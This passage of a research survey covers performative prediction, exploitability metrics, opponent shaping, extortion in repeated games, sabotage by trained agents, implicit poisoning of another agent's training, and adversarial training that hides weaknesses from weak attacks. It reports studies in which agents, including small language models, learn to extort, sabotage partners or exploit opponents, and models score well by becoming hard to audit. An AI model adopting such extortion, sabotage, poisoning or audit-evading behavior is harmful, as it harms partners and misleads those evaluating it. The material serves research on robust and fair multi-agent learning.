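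A simple case based on one of their examples shows the difference. Suppose a model predicts that members of a high-risk group will default with probability 50% + s, and members of an equally large low-risk group with probability 50% − s. Without the model's influence, the real probabilities would be 70% and 30%. The predictions change them to 70% + s/5 and 30% − s/5.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
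|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate, high-risk group | 75% | 83.3% |
| Actual default rate, high-risk group | 75% | 76.7% |
| Actual default rate, low-risk group | 25% | 23.3% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups but has a lower average error, because the exaggeration makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call lowering the error this way "steering", as opposed to "learning". Steering improves the model's score whether or not it leaves people better off. Here it causes extra defaults in one group and prevents the same number in the other.

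Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be the worst one available, by an arbitrarily large margin. In a one-number version of their example, the developer picks θ between −10 and 10, the model produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − θz. The developer retrains repeatedly, each time choosing the best θ for the latest data.

| θ | z | Loss | Regret with z held fixed |
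|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | −25 | 3.1 |
| 7.5 | 5.6 | −14.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.6 | 4.2 | −7.9 | 1.0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower loss is better, so the developer starts with one of the best possible models and moves toward the worst. Each new model is the best for the data just collected. Regret falls at every step, but loss rises because each change also makes the next data point worse. The example is constructed, but it meets the conditions under which Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model.

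They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is well behaved. In the example, this guarantee only places the two within 15 of each other, which is a weak bound because every allowed θ is within 10 of zero.

A developer cannot find the problem by checking the model against its own data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stable predictors as predictors that their own data cannot show to be suboptimal. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that developers first estimate how the data change with the model, then choose a model that does well after those changes.

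### Removing an opponent's options

Changing the environment to make an opponent's best response worse is often good play. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The game was zero-sum, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. At each moment, hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

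After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Within another 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter. The seekers couldn't move the locked ramps, because only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

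Locking the ramps made the seekers' best response less effective, and the hiders gained whatever the seekers lost. The hiders' exploitability fell because they had become harder to beat. Unlike the agent that cuts itself off from room X, they improved their own result measured from the start of the game.

But by about 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, because the physics allowed them to push the box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes as well. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders' defense against ramps to be the last stage. The best responses they had seen until then were a poor guide to what the seekers could eventually do.

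### Poisoning another agent's training

An agent can also change another agent's situation to control what it learns. Security researchers call this environment poisoning when an attacker alters the rewards or rules of the environment in which a victim trains. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study a less direct version in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker controls only the victim's peer, another agent in the same environment, and changes the peer's behavior so that the victim's best response is the policy the attacker wants.

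In their simplest example, the peer plays a or b. The victim can play a or b, which earns 1 if it matches the peer and 0 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which earns a fixed amount r. The peer normally always plays a, so the victim learns to play a and earns 1. Suppose r is 0.6 and the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the peer plays a and b equally often, the victim earns only 0.5 on average by playing either one, so its best response is to do nothing.

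The victim's payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.6, but the victim has no regret if the benchmark holds the peer's new behavior fixed. A developer who checked only whether the victim was best-responding would find nothing wrong.

The attack would fail if r were 0.4. One of the two actions always matches at least half the time, so no behavior by the peer could make doing nothing the best response. An attacker who could change the victim's rewards directly would only have to raise the payoff for doing nothing above 1. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack through a peer is possible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

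They also tested algorithms that look for attacks that need only small changes to the peer's behavior. In one task, the victim managed a warehouse's stock and the attacker controlled customer demand. In another, both agents moved left or right through nine states. Their search method usually found attacks that needed smaller changes than those found by simpler methods. Attacks became harder when the attacker controlled less of the peer's behavior. They also became harder when the victim chose its best response less exactly, because the attacker then had to make the target policy better than the alternatives by a wider margin.

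### Sabotage in trained agents

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a trained agent lowering its own regret or exploitability by degrading its environment. The usual setups give agents little opportunity to do this. In regret-based curricula, a separate designer normally chooses the level before the agent acts. The same is true of *SPADE* (2026), which trains language models on environments written by a designer and estimates regret by how much better the solver does with a hint than without one.

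In the closest experiments, agents damage a shared task because their training rewards them for a partner's poor results. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, and define it as behavior that goes against the agent's own interests in the underlying game and arises because training uses a different objective.

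One test used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two agents prepare and serve dishes for a shared reward. A method called adversarial diversity tries to produce agents with different playing styles by rewarding each agent for scoring high with its training partner and low with anyone else. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their training partners and 1.25 with others. The gap came from sabotage rather than incompatible ways of cooking. When the agents recognized that a partner was unfamiliar, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish.

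In another test, two agents earned rewards by collecting coins of the same color. The researchers added a square that took 0.1 points from both agents for every step either spent on it. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an earlier method meant to prevent sabotage, learned to use this square when they met unfamiliar partners, which led to large penalties for both sides.

PAIRED has the same problem if another player replaces the designer, because that player can earn a high regret reward by ruining the game for the protagonist. In a version of the coin game where the agents couldn't see each other's positions, a protagonist trained this way reached a reward of 0.13, compared with 0.93 under the method that Lauffer and colleagues propose.

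Their method requires every adversarial agent to play a best response to some possible partner. An agent may be difficult to work with, but it can't choose behavior that would be bad with everyone. In practice, each agent trains only to maximize its own game reward, alongside a manipulator that uses opponent shaping to steer the agent toward policies that expose weaknesses in others. In the small kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners, which suggests that the kitchen had no incompatible styles to find.

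The method can still find real weaknesses. One agent trained by self-play had learned to expect its partner to move around the kitchen clockwise. A partner that moved counterclockwise reduced their joint score from 240 to 4.6 without blocking anything on purpose. In zero-sum games the requirement has no effect, because hurting the opponent is already a best response.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found in *ROTATE* that the benchmark's starting point also matters when an agent tries to raise another agent's regret. They train an agent to work with unfamiliar teammates and reward each new teammate for the agent's regret, which is the gap between the score the teammate's ideal partner would get with it and the score the agent gets.

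Here, measuring from the start can encourage damage. Suppose a teammate and its ideal partner would earn 10, but the agent makes a wrong first move. After that move, the ideal partner could still earn 6, while the agent would earn 4. If the teammate then ruins the task, nobody can earn anything.

| | Teammate cooperates after the mistake | Teammate ruins the task after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
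| Regret measured from the start | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Regret measured after the mistake | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If regret is measured from the start of the task, ruining the task does not lower the benchmark, because the ideal partner never makes the mistake. A teammate rewarded for raising the agent's regret then gains by ruining the task. Measuring regret after the mistake reverses this incentive, because the damage lowers the benchmark too. An agent trained to lower its regret and a teammate trained to raise it therefore need regret measured from different points.

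Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game where two actions lead to cooperation and a third loses the team a point and ends the game. Teammates rewarded for regret measured from the start of the game almost always chose the third action in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE instead measures regret from the situations that come up during play, and gives teammates a bonus for how much an ideal partner could achieve with them from there. Teammates trained with ROTATE almost never chose the third action in any of the 341 situations.

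ROTATE had a higher average score with unfamiliar teammates than six other methods in five of six cooperative tasks. The exception was a kitchen task where each agent could prepare dishes alone. More cooperative teammates weren't always better for training. In one kitchen, a moderate bonus produced agents that did better with new teammates than a large bonus did.

Wang and colleagues treat sabotage as a property of the training objective, because the same behavior can have different causes. Their example is a robot cook that stops working for the rest of the session if a partner comes too close. The robot may have learned to do this because its objective puts safety first or because stopping increases its partner's regret, and an observer could not tell which from its behavior alone.

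## Does training reward commitment, threats and punishment?

A robot cook that stops working whenever a partner comes too close gives the partner a reason to keep its distance. If the partner learns to do so, the robot never has to stop and loses no work by making the threat. Because the response payoff scores an agent after the others have adjusted to it, it includes the full benefit of a threat that works but not the work that would be lost by carrying it out.

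The game of Chicken shows the effect in its simplest form. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

A driver's best response is to swerve if the other driver commits to going straight, and to go straight if the other commits to swerving.

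| Score for the driver who commits | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | −1 | −100 |
| Response payoff | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on worst-case payoff learns to swerve, and an agent trained on response payoff learns to go straight. Unlike in the game of U and D, the leader gains at the expense of the follower, who would have got 0 if both had swerved. If two agents both learned to go straight, each loses 100, because each was trained as if the other would give way.

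### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A threat can also work with much lower stakes. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Press and Dyson found strategies that let one player, the extorter, claim a fixed multiple of the other's gains.

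The extorter remembers only the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. This is their example for a factor of 3:

| Last round | Extorter's payoff minus 1 | Victim's payoff minus 1 | First number minus 3 × second | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
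| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each probability in the last column is 1/26 of the number in the fourth column, plus 1 if the extorter has just cooperated. After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13.

Over a long match, the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so these adjustments must average zero. The fourth column then averages zero too, which means that, whatever the victim does:

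extorter's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (victim's average payoff − 1)

Press and Dyson prove this relationship in a different way, using determinants, and show that the extorter can choose any factor from 1 upward.

The victim can raise its own payoff only by raising the extorter's three times as much, and its best response is to cooperate in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. This gives the extorter (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73 a round, and the victim (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. A victim that always defects gets 1. Press and Dyson prove that the victim gains no advantage from having a longer memory than the extorter.

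Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a factor of 1. The table shows what happens when the victim best-responds.

| Factor | Extorter's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Limit for very large factors | 4.33 | 1 |

The extorter's response payoff rises with the factor, although the two players' total falls. These strategies all have the same worst-case payoff, 1. The players' payoffs add up to at least 2 in every round, so under the equation above neither player can average less than 1. No strategy can guarantee more than 1, because the opponent might always defect.

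The victim's reluctance to cooperate limits how much the extorter can demand. Cooperating gains the victim 0.91 a round when the extortion factor is 3, but almost nothing when the factor is very large, so a victim that learns imprecisely might never discover that cooperating raises its payoff.

Extortion also requires commitment. If the victim always cooperates, the extorter could earn 5 by always defecting, and if the victim refuses to cooperate, the extorter would do better to lower its demand. Press and Dyson compare extortion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A victim who thinks the extorter might back down has a reason to refuse. But if the extorter has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, the victim loses by refusing.

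Best-response training can automatically commit an agent to its threats. When developers freeze an agent and train another to respond to it, the frozen agent carries out every threat in its policy, no matter how much reward it loses by doing so.

People also give in to such strategies. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computers. An extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one when the match was long enough and the subjects knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate players finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

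### Agents that learned to extort

Press and Dyson found extortion through algebra, but training can also produce it. Lu and colleagues' method, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), treats the opponent's learning as part of one long game. At each of 100 steps, the M-FOS agent sees both players' current policies and chooses its own next policy, while the opponent updates its policy with its usual learning rule. Training maximizes the agent's total payoff over all the steps, whereas LOLA looks only one learning step ahead.

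Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

| M-FOS trained against | M-FOS agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

"Model-Free Opponent Shaping" also trained its agent, M-FOS, against an opponent that sees the agent's next policy and calculates a best response to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and its policy came close to the strategies that Press and Dyson described. It did even better against the ordinary learner. It played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust. The learner scored less than it would have under mutual defection, and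 extortion alone cannot push any opponent's score that low.

The result against LOLA depended on the optimization algorithm. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better result for each matchup. One found the strategy that beat LOLA, while the other settled at a score of about −1 for both players. A researcher who had tried only the second would have concluded that LOLA was hard to exploit.

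Training against copies of itself made M-FOS much less greedy. Lu and colleagues started by pairing it with ordinary learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. The final policies were close to tit-for-tat.

In Chicken, shaping had worse effects. LOLA learned to head straight after its first update, which earned 0.94 against ordinary learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96. When M-FOS played LOLA, the result depended on which agent committed first. M-FOS gave way and scored −0.94 when it started from a random policy. When it could choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

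Later experiments reproduced the extortion. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that every shaping method it tested led to extortion-like policies in a longer prisoner's dilemma, and that such policies also appeared in a coin-collecting game.

Language models can also learn to shape their opponents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. One copy updated its policy after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other. The shaper instead steered its opponent into outcomes the shaper could exploit, and did the same in Chicken and in matching pennies, a zero-sum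 guessing game. In Stag Hunt, the same method helped both players coordinate.

Extortion can work on a victim that doesn't retrain. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a small sequence model against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The model learned to identify its opponent within a 100-round match and best-respond. They then froze the model and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort it. The frozen model was vulnerable because it could adapt. In these experiments, the player whose strategy changed more slowly had the advantage, because the faster one had to treat that strategy as fixed.

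Weis and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion. When they trained two of their extorters against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents that played half their matches against other learners and half against random fixed strategies also learned to cooperate. The agents learned to defect if they faced only one other learner, or if the researchers told them whom they were facing.

The two agents had to keep adapting for this to work. If two players with fixed factor-3 strategies meet, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero and both players get the payoff of mutual defection. Mutual extortion is also a safer route to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma than in Chicken, where LOLA's threats lowered both players' payoffs so much that there was little left to learn from.

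### Low exploitability through deterrence

With more than two players, an agent can use threats to lower its measured exploitability. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. All players write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and players usually need this help to win. Most of the research discussed here uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk to each other.

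Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, define exploitability for this game as:

e(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ\* of vᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π) ]

This is NashConv divided by the number of players, N, where π is the players' policies and vᵢ is player i's expected score. Under the scoring that Gray and colleagues use, the players' scores add up to 1, so seven copies of one agent average 1/7, or about 14%. The formula gives the extra score a single best-responding player could win against six copies, averaged over the seven starting positions. Researchers can only find a lower bound for it, by training an exploiter. Even so, strong Diplomacy agents have turned out to be exploitable.

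*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) warns that an agent can do well on such a test without being good at the game. All the copies could play moves fixed in advance and unite to defeat anyone who does something else. The warning concerns a quick version of the test, in which the exploiter sees only a few samples of the agents' play, but using an exact best response would not solve the problem. Suppose the fixed moves give every player a score of 1/7, and six copies together can reduce any deviator's score to 0. The best response is then to play the fixed moves too, so exploitability is 0.

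These agents had low exploitability because the other players were copies of them and would help punish anyone who deviated from the fixed moves. In a game with six strangers who don't know those moves, all six deviate on the first turn, and the agent has no allies to help punish them.

In this case the formula measures deterrence, which takes much less skill than playing well. The copies only have to notice a deviation and outnumber the deviator. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever hurts the opponent helps the player, so a strategy that punishes every deviation effectively is a good strategy. With more players, a punisher can lower its own payoff along with the deviator's. The formula doesn't include that loss, because the best response is not to deviate and so the punishment never happens.

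### A defector that ignores the threat

Deterrence fails against an opponent who does not respond to it, and Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, measured by how much. Six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, one unit becomes available and every agent either claims it or yields:

- A single claimer gets the whole unit.
- Two or more claimers waste a fraction c of the unit and split the rest equally.
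- If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least.

The cooperators train for a high and even payoff among themselves, while a defector tries to collect as much as it can. If a cooperator contests a lone defector's claim, each gets (1 − c)/2, which is 0.35 when c is 0.3 and 0.05 when c is 0.9. Otherwise, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Savcı measures exploitation as the defector's share of everything the agents received, divided by its fair share of one sixth. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means the defector got everything. One group of cooperators trained only against a defector that always claims. Another trained in a league, against a growing collection of defectors that had each learned to exploit an earlier version of the team. Savcı then froze the cooperators and tested them with new defectors.

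| Cooperators' training | Defector in the test | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a defector that always claims | Newly trained | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League | Newly trained | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League | Always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

The first two rows suggest that league training made the team robust, most of all at c = 0.9. At the two lower levels of c, two other methods that trained the team against defectors that learn did about as well, so the benefit came from facing a defector that adapts.

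The newly trained defector scored low because it had learned to avoid punishment. At c = 0.5 and c = 0.9, it claimed almost nothing in the first three quarters of the game, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the cooperators had little time left to punish it. At c = 0.9, a defector programmed to claim at every step took about two thirds of everything the agents received, compared with one fifth for the trained defector.

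These figures are shares, and a large share can be a small amount. Suppose c is 0.9 and one cooperator contests every claim. The defector gets half of what is left after the waste, which gives it a score of 3 but only 5 units in 100 steps. An equal share with no waste would be almost 17 units. A defector trying to maximize its units is therefore right to hold back, and the higher score of the defector that always claims doesn't prove that training missed a better response. But the contests also leave the five cooperators with only 5 units between them, instead of about 83.

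An audit by a trained exploiter therefore estimates what an attacker who cares about its own payoff will do once it has learned how the team retaliates. It is a poor guide to the behavior of an attacker who wants to do damage, doesn't recognize the punishment or has committed to ignoring it. So outside two-player zero-sum games, an auditor has to measure both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss.

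Savcı proposes testing with both a trained defector and a committed one and reporting the worse result. The timing of defection is also informative, because a defector that waits for the last few steps has found a profitable exploit and is only avoiding retaliation. It also helps to test the team without an attacker. Agents trained with SOTO, an earlier method for teaching fairness, got a perfect exploitation score of 1 because they all claimed at every step, but at c = 0.9 they wasted 90% of the resource even without an attacker.

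If c is 1, contesting a claim destroys the whole unit and gains the cooperator nothing. Hand-written rules based on tit-for-tat or grim trigger held learning defectors to exactly 1 in this setting. League-trained cooperators, which punished only some of the time, let them reach about 1.8. Savcı concludes that the learned policies could detect defectors well enough but lacked credibility. Training had not produced the commitment that the fixed rules had from the start.

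### Cooperation that depends on punishment

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that agents should sometimes threaten or punish others. In its version of Diplomacy, nobody wins by conquest. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and each year a player gets points equal to the number of supply centers it controls minus the number of its military units. All the players can therefore gain by disarming, but others can easily take a disarmed player's supply centers.

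Mukobi and colleagues had several language models play the game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which were among the best available in 2023, achieved higher joint welfare than random play when each played against copies of itself. The researchers then replaced one player with an exploiter. It cooperated until the other players had no more than ten units in total or three years had passed. Then it attacked, using a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained for ordinary Diplomacy. Once it held more than ten supply centers, or only two years remained, it disarmed again to collect points.

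A single exploiter could gain at the others' expense. The models kept disarming while a neighbor was attacking, did not organize a joint defense, and continued to describe the attacker's intentions as peaceful. Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the ability to punish defectors, which cooperation requires. The estimates are rough because each choice of exploiters was tested in only one game, and newer models may respond differently.

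Mukobi and colleagues' theory supports the same point. They prove that, on a simplified map with at least six players, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to take a nearby neutral supply center and then disarm in an agreed year, with the others retaliating against anyone who breaks the agreement. This holds for every possible year except the one two years before the end, when an attacker could rob its neighbors before they had time to respond. Disarming earlier is better for everyone, but it demands more of the punishers, who have to rearm and coordinate against an attacker.

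Without the retaliation, a player could profit by attacking its disarmed neighbors. In a similar case from Savcı's experiments, a team trained only to be fair learned to yield every time, and a single defector took everything. Such agents really are easy to exploit, and penalizing exploitability would push them toward a defense they need.

### Deterrents and extortion

Tit-for-tat and the factor-3 extorter make the same threat, since either can hold an opponent who refuses to cooperate to 1 point a round, but they differ in what they demand. An opponent who gives in to tit-for-tat gets 3, the same as from mutual cooperation without threats, while one who gives in to the extorter gets 1.91. One could therefore define a deterrent as a threat that leaves those who comply no worse off than without it.

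The answer then depends on what would have happened without the threat. Against the extorter, the victim scores about 1.09 points a round less than under mutual cooperation, but 0.91 more than under mutual defection.

Matching an agent with copies of itself avoids this choice. Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each, two fixed factor-3 extorters get 1 each, and two LOLA agents in Chicken crash. Training M-FOS against itself turned an extorter into something close to tit-for-tat, which suggests the self-matching test could also work as a training objective. The test is less useful when the roles are unequal, because an agent that only sells never faces its own tactics as a buyer. The Diplomacy agents that play fixed moves would also pass the test, since copies of them never punish one another.

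Those agents punish the wrong behavior, because they attack anyone who deviates, including a player whose move would help everyone. Welfare Diplomacy has an equilibrium with the same flaw, in which all players keep their armies until the last winter. If one disarms early, the others occupy its undefended supply centers. This equilibrium and the one in which everybody disarms in the first year both have zero exploitability, although the second gives every player more points. A developer who wants only the kind of punishment that supports the second equilibrium has to check what triggers the punishment and how well the players do when nobody deviates.

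Resisting extortion requires a threat as well. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can restore fairness when an opponent tries to extort. A player who refuses an unfair offer accepts a loss now in the hope that the other will back down, and so does an extorter who refuses to lower its demand.

In some conflicts, even the fair outcome is in dispute. Mukobi and colleagues describe a map on which two players border the same neutral province. Giving it to either player is an equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without hurting another, and each player prefers the outcome in which it gets the province. If both threaten to fight for it, each can describe its own threat as a deterrent and the other's as extortion. Exploitability and response payoff cannot settle the dispute, because neither contains information about who is entitled to the province.

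## What happens when the best response is only approximate?

A poker solver can compute an exact best response, but in most large games someone has to search for one. The usual method is to freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it. No exploiter can do better than a best response, so its winnings give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In a two-player zero-sum game:

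measured exploitability = true exploitability − the exploiter's shortfall from a best response

When the best response is only approximate, an agent can lower its measured exploitability either by becoming harder to beat or by making its weaknesses harder for the search to find.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True exploitability | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Exploiter's shortfall | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Measured exploitability | 0.25 | 0.1 |

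Agent B gets the better score, although a better exploiter would win far more from it. The exploiter misses a profitable attack, whereas the deterred defectors in Savcı's experiments held back because attacking earlier would have lost them more than they gained.

### Single-step attacks on image classifiers

The clearest documented case comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, developers generate such images throughout training and teach the model to label them correctly. With θ for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and L for the model's error, or loss, the objective is:

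min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no pixel changes by more than ε

The inner maximization is the attacker's best response, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, and then changes every pixel by ε in that direction:

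δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one. It finds much better attacks, but with N steps, training takes about N times as long as ordinary training.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the single-step objective has two different kinds of solution. In the first, no small alteration causes a high loss, so the model is robust. In the second, the loss curves so sharply around each image that an attacker who follows the slope calculated there misses the alterations that cause a high loss. Suppose only one pixel matters. Brightening it a tiny amount raises the loss, so the attacker brightens it by the full ε, but by then the loss has dropped back to 0.1. Darkening it by ε would have given a loss of 3, which the attacker could not tell from the slope at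 the original image. Tramèr and colleagues call the second kind of solution degenerate and compare it to reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

They found this behavior in a large image classifier that Kurakin and others had trained against a single-step attack. The table shows how often this classifier and an ordinary model mislabeled images.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Model trained against single-step attacks |
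|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The model was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as it was on unaltered images. Adding a small random step before the attack raised its error rate to 64.8%. The random step did more damage than an extra gradient step, so near the original images the model's gradient was less useful to the attack than a random direction.

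Adversarial training had also weakened the attack. Attack images generated with the ordinary model made a different, undefended classifier err 39.2% of the time, but those generated with the adversarially trained model made it err only 31.1% of the time. If training had only taught the model to resist strong attacks, those attacks should still have worked as well on other models.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the collapse "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested them with a PGD attack that took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

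| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| The same, with a step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| The same, with a step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Accuracy under the PGD attack fell to zero on the training images too, so the model had not simply memorized its data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the problem as overfitting to a weak attack and reports that it also occurs with a second single-step attack.

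But the table also shows that a weak attacker can be good enough. Starting from a random point gave most of the robustness of seven-step training in less than a fifth of the time. To check that this robustness was real, Wong and colleagues trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and calculated their exact robustness with a solver, which isn't possible for large networks. At the smaller of two attack sizes, the network trained with single steps had an accuracy of 97.53% under PGD and an exact worst-case accuracy of 96.8%, so PGD had overestimated its worst-case accuracy by less than one percentage point.

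Several years after these results, researchers are still trying to make single-step training reliable because it takes little compute. *SORA* (2026) lists several families of fixes, including added noise and adjustable step sizes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) says the field still lacks a systematic explanation.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives an example. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% during a single pass through the training images. Pan repeated the training and saved the model every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under the same attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

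Pan also kept a running average of the model's weights, which stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss never changed by more than 7.5%. The collapsed model did not have a lower loss than the averaged one. On this account, the model becomes hard to search because its weights drift by chance, not because training pushes it that way. Training doesn't correct the drift because it barely changes the loss.

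This weakens the claim that approximate best-response training rewards hard-to-search agents, but it does not remove the danger. Accuracy against the single-step attack jumps when the collapse happens, so a developer who chose the model with the highest such accuracy would pick a collapsed one. A somewhat stronger test can fail too. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model.

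Pan resets the model to its averaged weights whenever its accuracy under the ten-step attack drops. Together with a training method designed to keep the average robust, this prevented collapse in every run, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Detecting the drop also requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, so a developer who already trains against the strongest available exploiter has no stronger one to detect a collapse with.

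### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Self-play in a zero-sum game resembles adversarial training, since each player keeps learning to beat the other. Idealized versions provably reach an equilibrium, which might suggest that a superhuman self-play program would be hard to exploit.

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

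The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing prematurely and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% against a KataGo without the passing restriction that searched ten million positions per move.

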